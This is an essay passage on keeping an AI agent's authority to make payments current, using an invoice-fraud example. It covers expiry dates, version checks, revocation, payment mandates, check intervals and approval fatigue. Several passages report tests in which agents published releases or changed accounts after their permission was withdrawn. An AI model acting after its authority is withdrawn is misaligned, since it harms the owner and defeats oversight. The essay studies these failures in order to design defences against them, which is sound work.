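The simplest way to keep authority current is to give it an *expiry date*. On Monday the owner allows the agent to pay the invoice until noon on Wednesday. When the invoice arrives on Thursday, the payment system rejects it and the agent has to ask again. If the owner had chosen Friday, the money would have gone to the thieves. The owner has to guess in advance how long conditions will last. A short expiry date also blocks legitimate payments, for instance when an honest supplier sends an invoice a week late.

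A *single-use permission* allows one payment of a stated amount to a stated account and then stops working. It prevents a different mistake, paying twice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and asks two other agents to help. Each buys one and stays within its own limit, but together they exceed the user's. A retry after a lost connection can also cause a duplicate purchase.

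A single-use permission does little about outdated account details if the owner issues it on Monday, but it is more useful if the software issues it seconds before the payment. In Santos-Grueiro's design, an approval service confirms that the owner's approval still holds, then issues a short-lived permission for that exact payment. The payment system uses up the permission in the same step as it sends the money. If the permission lasts 30 seconds and the two systems' clocks are each within one second of the true time, the payment can happen at most 32 seconds after issue. The owner could still withdraw approval within those seconds and fail to stop the payment, but that interval is about half a minute instead of three days.

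### Conditions and version numbers

The owner could also attach *conditions* to Monday's instruction, so that the payment system would pay only if the supplier's account is still marked as verified and has no unresolved warnings on record. The system would check both conditions on Thursday, as part of making the payment.

The check has to be part of the payment because conditions can change between the two. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on a database with 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. They changed the data after the software had checked it but before it acted. With a separate check, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe, the same as with no check. When the database checked the conditions and made the change in a single step, none were unsafe.

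With *version numbers*, the owner does not have to predict what might go wrong. Suppose the supplier's record is version 7 on Monday, and the owner's approval applies only to that version. On Wednesday the bookkeeper reads the email and puts a hold on the account, which makes the record version 8. Thursday's payment fails because the approval was for version 7. It would also fail if the bookkeeper had only corrected the supplier's phone number.

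Zheng and colleagues measured this trade-off. When a change didn't affect whether the action was safe, checking the record's version still blocked the action 80% of the time, while checking conditions never did. But the condition check missed all five dangers that the researchers had left out of its conditions. A business making a few large payments can tolerate the false alarms, since each takes only a phone call to resolve. One that places thousands of small orders may prefer to check conditions and accept that it will occasionally miss a danger. It could also recheck the conditions when the version number changes, instead of blocking the order.

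The software should keep its own record of which version the model has read. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, because a model sometimes wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and that number happened to match the new version. No decisions led to unsafe changes when the software used its own record.

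Permissions can have version numbers too. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) describes a system that approves and queues a share order under version 41 of an agent's authority. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The system then rejects the queued order and would have to approve it again under the new limit. Shajari has tested the idea only with simulated trades. For the business owner, lowering the agent's spending limit on Wednesday would also stop queued payments above the new limit.

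None of this helps if nobody reads the supplier's email, because the account is still marked as verified, the record is still version 7, and the payment goes through.

### Fresh approval and withdrawal

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should authorise each action when the agent attempts it, not rely on broad trust given at the start. In the invoice example, the agent could read and file documents freely but would need *reauthorisation* before sending money. A person could approve the payment, or software could check it against the owner's rules.

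Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain and OpenHands, two toolkits for building agents, did not recheck the approval or the outside facts after somebody had confirmed an action. So if the owner confirms a payment at nine and the agent makes it at noon, a warning that arrives at ten has no effect.

Software can also withdraw authority automatically when a particular event occurs. When the owner gives the instruction on Monday, the software lists events that should suspend it, such as a report of stolen bank details or a dispute over the goods. It then checks incoming messages against that list. Wednesday's email matches, so the software puts the payment on hold and alerts the owner, even if the bookkeeper never opens the message.

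*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) tests whether AI assistants change a plan when later news affects it. In one example, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces a power cut at a substation, without mentioning the restaurant or its district. To connect the announcement to the dinner, the assistant has to know that the substation supplies that district. Half of the 128 cases called for a change of plan, and assistants that received no later news were right exactly half the time, however good their original information.

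Next, whenever a decision was made, the researchers had a model list the events that would upset it. Checking news against these lists caught 92% of the important notices and let through 20 of 96 misleading ones. Checking it against everything the assistant knew about the plan caught all the important notices but let through 89 of the misleading ones. In a test of three models, the two weaker ones abandoned every plan when they received irrelevant news of a disruption that would end before the plan began, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept every plan.

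Merimi and colleagues' system treated the news as true, but a payment system cannot, because criminals also send false warnings. A match should therefore only pause the payment until somebody has phoned the supplier.

Withdrawing permission also comes too late for some actions. Zhou and Zhang point out that cancelling an agent's access does not cancel a request it has already submitted, and that nobody can take back information that has reached its recipient. If the connection fails during a payment, withdrawing permission prevents a second attempt, but the business still has to ask the bank whether the first one succeeded.

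An agent whose action is blocked can fall back on one it still has permission to take. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs in a program and then had to publish the result. The owner had quietly withdrawn permission to publish to the live service. When the release system checked only the code, the three models published to the live service in all 12 runs. When it also checked the permission, it blocked the live release every time, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent published to a test site that it still had permission to use. A payment agent could have a similar fallback, such as preparing the payment and leaving it for the owner to release.

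### A valid credential for an outdated permission

Software usually proves that it has permission by presenting a *credential*, a digital token issued by another system. The receiving system can confirm that the token is genuine and has not expired, but not that the owner still wants the action. Ibrahim and Li (2026) note in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, so they cannot reflect a change in circumstances. By Thursday the owner may have withdrawn the approval, or the bookkeeper may have paid the invoice by hand, but the agent's token would look the same.

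The token may leave out some of the owner's limits. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, while the system issues a token that permits sending any mail. The mail service then correctly accepts a message that the user never allowed. Similarly, the owner may have approved paying one invoice to one account, while the bank receives a token for payments up to $25,000.

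A system can combine facts that are each true and infer a permission that nobody gave. Suppose the owner approves paying the supplier's old account. The supplier then reports a new account, and the owner approves that one too, but becomes suspicious and withdraws the second approval. A careless system might check separately whether the invoice has a current approval and whether somebody approved the account now on file. Both checks pass, so the system pays the new account, although the only remaining approval is for the old one. Santos-Grueiro's solution requires a single approval to satisfy every condition.

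Standard tests of AI agents can miss whether an agent still has permission to act. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from a widely used benchmark and had the account holder withdraw permission just before the agent's first change to the account. Four of the five models made the change every time. They still received full marks because the benchmark checks only whether the final records are correct.

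### When the agent itself changes

Suppose that nothing happens to the supplier, but on Wednesday the software firm replaces the model that runs the payment agent. On Thursday, the agent may behave differently from the one the owner authorized. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls this the problem of *authorization continuity*, or when a permission still holds after a change in the agent or in what it is doing.

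Under one proposal, the owner starts by listing the changes that the permission will survive and setting a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under it. For example, the owner might accept security fixes but not a new model, and set a ceiling of $25,000 per payment to listed suppliers. If the firm then replaces the model, the permission is suspended until the owner renews it, even if the next payment is well below the ceiling.

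Below the ceiling, the system can reduce the agent's authority at any time, but may increase it only on specified evidence. An agent that has paid 500 invoices correctly might have its limit raised from $5,000 to $10,000 per payment. A record of success cannot justify raising the ceiling itself, because the agent helps produce that record and benefits from it.

Zhang and Zhang's list of relevant changes includes new tools, tasks passed to other agents, and outside text saved to the agent's long-term memory. A change of task also counts, because an agent that moves from drafting a payment to sending it has taken on a much more serious job, even if its software is identical.

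They prove that an agent cannot exceed the ceiling if an independent monitor sees every protected action and the agent cannot alter the monitor. They have not tested the scheme on working agents. The list of acceptable changes could be hard to write, because firms that host agents update them often and few business owners could judge which updates matter. If every update suspended the permission, owners would soon renew it without checking what had changed.

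### Payments while the owner is away

The payments industry is building standards for AI agents that buy things unsupervised. Google started the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and gave it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. A new version released at the same time covers purchases made while the user is absent, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale (Nawrocki, 2026). The FIDO Alliance is developing specifications for such payments, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

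Under AP2, a user who is present approves the final purchase. A user who will be absent signs an *open mandate*, which sets limits on what the agent may buy and how it may pay. When the agent finds a purchase within those limits, it completes a *closed mandate* for that transaction. According to a guide from the company Eco, the limits can include the budget, the permitted payees and a range of dates, and the specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.

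For the invoice, the owner might sign an open mandate on Monday for one payment of up to $20,000 to this supplier before the end of the week. Thursday's payment would meet all of those limits. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes mandates as "a durable record of consent" (Kaushik). Such a record would settle many disputes, for instance if the owner denied agreeing to the payment or if the agent had spent $30,000. But because the owner gave that consent on Monday, the payment system would also need current information to protect the owner on Thursday, such as the supplier's confirmation that the account still belongs to it.

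### How often to check

Checking constantly is expensive, and checking rarely leaves errors in place for longer. A short calculation gives a reasonable compromise for some tasks.

Suppose an agent reorders stock using a price list that changes about once every 20 days, so changes arrive at a rate of r = 0.05 a day. Each day the agent works from an old list costs the business l = $100. Comparing the list with the supplier's current one costs c = $2 in staff time. If staff do this every T days, the checks cost c/T a day. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average and costs lT/2. With r changes a day, the average daily cost is about

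c/T + rlT/2.

To find the lowest cost, set the derivative with respect to T to zero, which gives −c/T² + rl/2 = 0. The best interval is therefore

T = √(2c/(rl)).

With these figures, the best interval is T = √(4/5), or about 0.9 days, and the average cost is about $4.50 a day. Checking once a week would cost about $17.80 a day, nearly all from old prices, while checking every six hours would cost about $8.60, nearly all in staff time. If software could make the comparison for two cents, a hundredth of the current cost, the best interval would fall to about two hours, a tenth as long.

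The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate. Merimi and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that real facts change in bursts. The formula also assumes that every check finds and immediately fixes any error, and that the loss grows steadily while the information is out of date. It counts each change separately, so it is accurate only when the interval between checks is short compared with the time between changes. With a check every 30 days, the formula puts the list out of date for an average of 22.5 days out of 30. The true average is about 14.5, because a second change to a list that is already wrong adds no further days.

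The assumption about losses doesn't hold for a single irreversible act. An outdated account number costs nothing until the agent pays, and then it costs the whole $20,000 at once. The risk depends on how old the latest check is at that moment. Suppose a supplier changes its account once in 1,000 days on average. If the business last checked a day before paying, there is roughly a 0.1% chance that the account has changed since, for an average loss of $20. Another $2 check just before the payment removes nearly all of that risk, so it is worth making by the Hand formula's comparison, even if the business already checks every 0.9 days.

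### What repeated checks cost

Software can repeat a check with almost no delay, but a check that needs a person takes longer. In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, operations that went through the new approval monitor took about a twentieth of a second, on average less than a thousandth of a second longer than with a direct authorisation check.

People who receive too many requests may stop reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue* or consent fatigue. Suppose a business pays 40 invoices a week and its agent asks for approval five times per invoice, or 200 times a week. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the owner will see a bad one about every 25 weeks, after about 5,000 requests. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. Zhang and Zhang name fatigue as a cost of narrow permissions, and Zhou and Zhang recommend fewer requests, but neither paper measured how quickly attention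 fades.

Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related steps into one clear request. The owner could then approve each invoice once, and hear from the agent again only if something relevant has changed. That reduces the 200 requests to 40, or to a handful if the owner also sets a standing rule for small payments to regular suppliers. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found approvals of this kind remaining in force after their purpose had ended, so the rule needs an expiry date or conditions of its own.

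Waiting for a person also takes time. An agent that must ask before buying concert tickets will usually lose them. When many agents work together, people may be unable to keep up at all. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among its concerns.

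The payment system may also be unable to reach the approval service on Thursday. If it refuses to pay, one outage stops every payment the business makes, but if it pays anyway, nobody can withdraw a permission during an outage. For a large payment, refusing is better because a late fee is much smaller than a $20,000 loss. Some treaties similarly require mines to become harmless when nobody controls them any longer. In other tasks, stopping is the dangerous option. An agent that keeps vaccines cold should not turn off the cooling because its permission has expired. Since nobody can instruct an agent that has lost contact, its owner should decide in advance what it does in that situation.

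### Whose decision a renewal is

A renewal gives a court another decision to judge. Suppose that at five on Wednesday, with the supplier's email already in the inbox, the owner clicks a button to let the agent carry on for another week. Under an instruction-time rule, the court would then consider what the owner knew, or should have found out, by that time, as well as what the owner knew on Monday. If Rendulic had had to renew his order every two weeks, the tribunal could have examined a decision from late November, by which time he no longer expected an invasion from the east.

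Frequent renewals therefore bring an instruction-time rule closer to an action-time rule. They also avoid the main weakness of the action-time rule, because the court can look at a choice someone actually made shortly beforehand instead of imagining what an attentive owner would have done on Thursday.

That is true only if a person renewed the permission. If software renews it every hour because its conditions still hold, no one has reconsidered it. The choice of conditions is then the decision to examine. The owner may have made that choice on Monday, or the software firm may have made it for all its customers months earlier.

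A person can also renew an agent's authority with too little thought or information for the renewal to mean much. Suppose on Thursday the agent shows the owner an invoice number, an amount and a button marked "approve". The owner presses it within two seconds, as with the other 39 invoices that week. The firm now has a record that the owner approved this payment, and will argue that the loss is the owner's fault. But the request did not show the supplier's email, though the agent had access to the inbox. The owner had formal control without the information needed to use it, like the drone operator whose superiors withhold the data behind a target.

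A court should give such an approval weight only to the extent that the owner had enough information and time to find a good reason to refuse, and refusing was practical. Zhou and Zhang want approval requests to explain what extra access they would give and whether the agent could manage with less. For a renewal, the most useful information is what has changed since the last approval. If the request had begun with "this supplier reported stolen bank details yesterday", the owner would have had little excuse for approving it.

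Owners are sometimes at fault when an approval request tells them too little. Some will have switched off warnings they found annoying, or chosen a cheaper product that does not read email. If neither the owner nor the firm could have known about the theft, Thursday's approval adds almost nothing to Monday's instruction. To tell these cases apart, a court would need a record of what the owner saw as well as what they approved.
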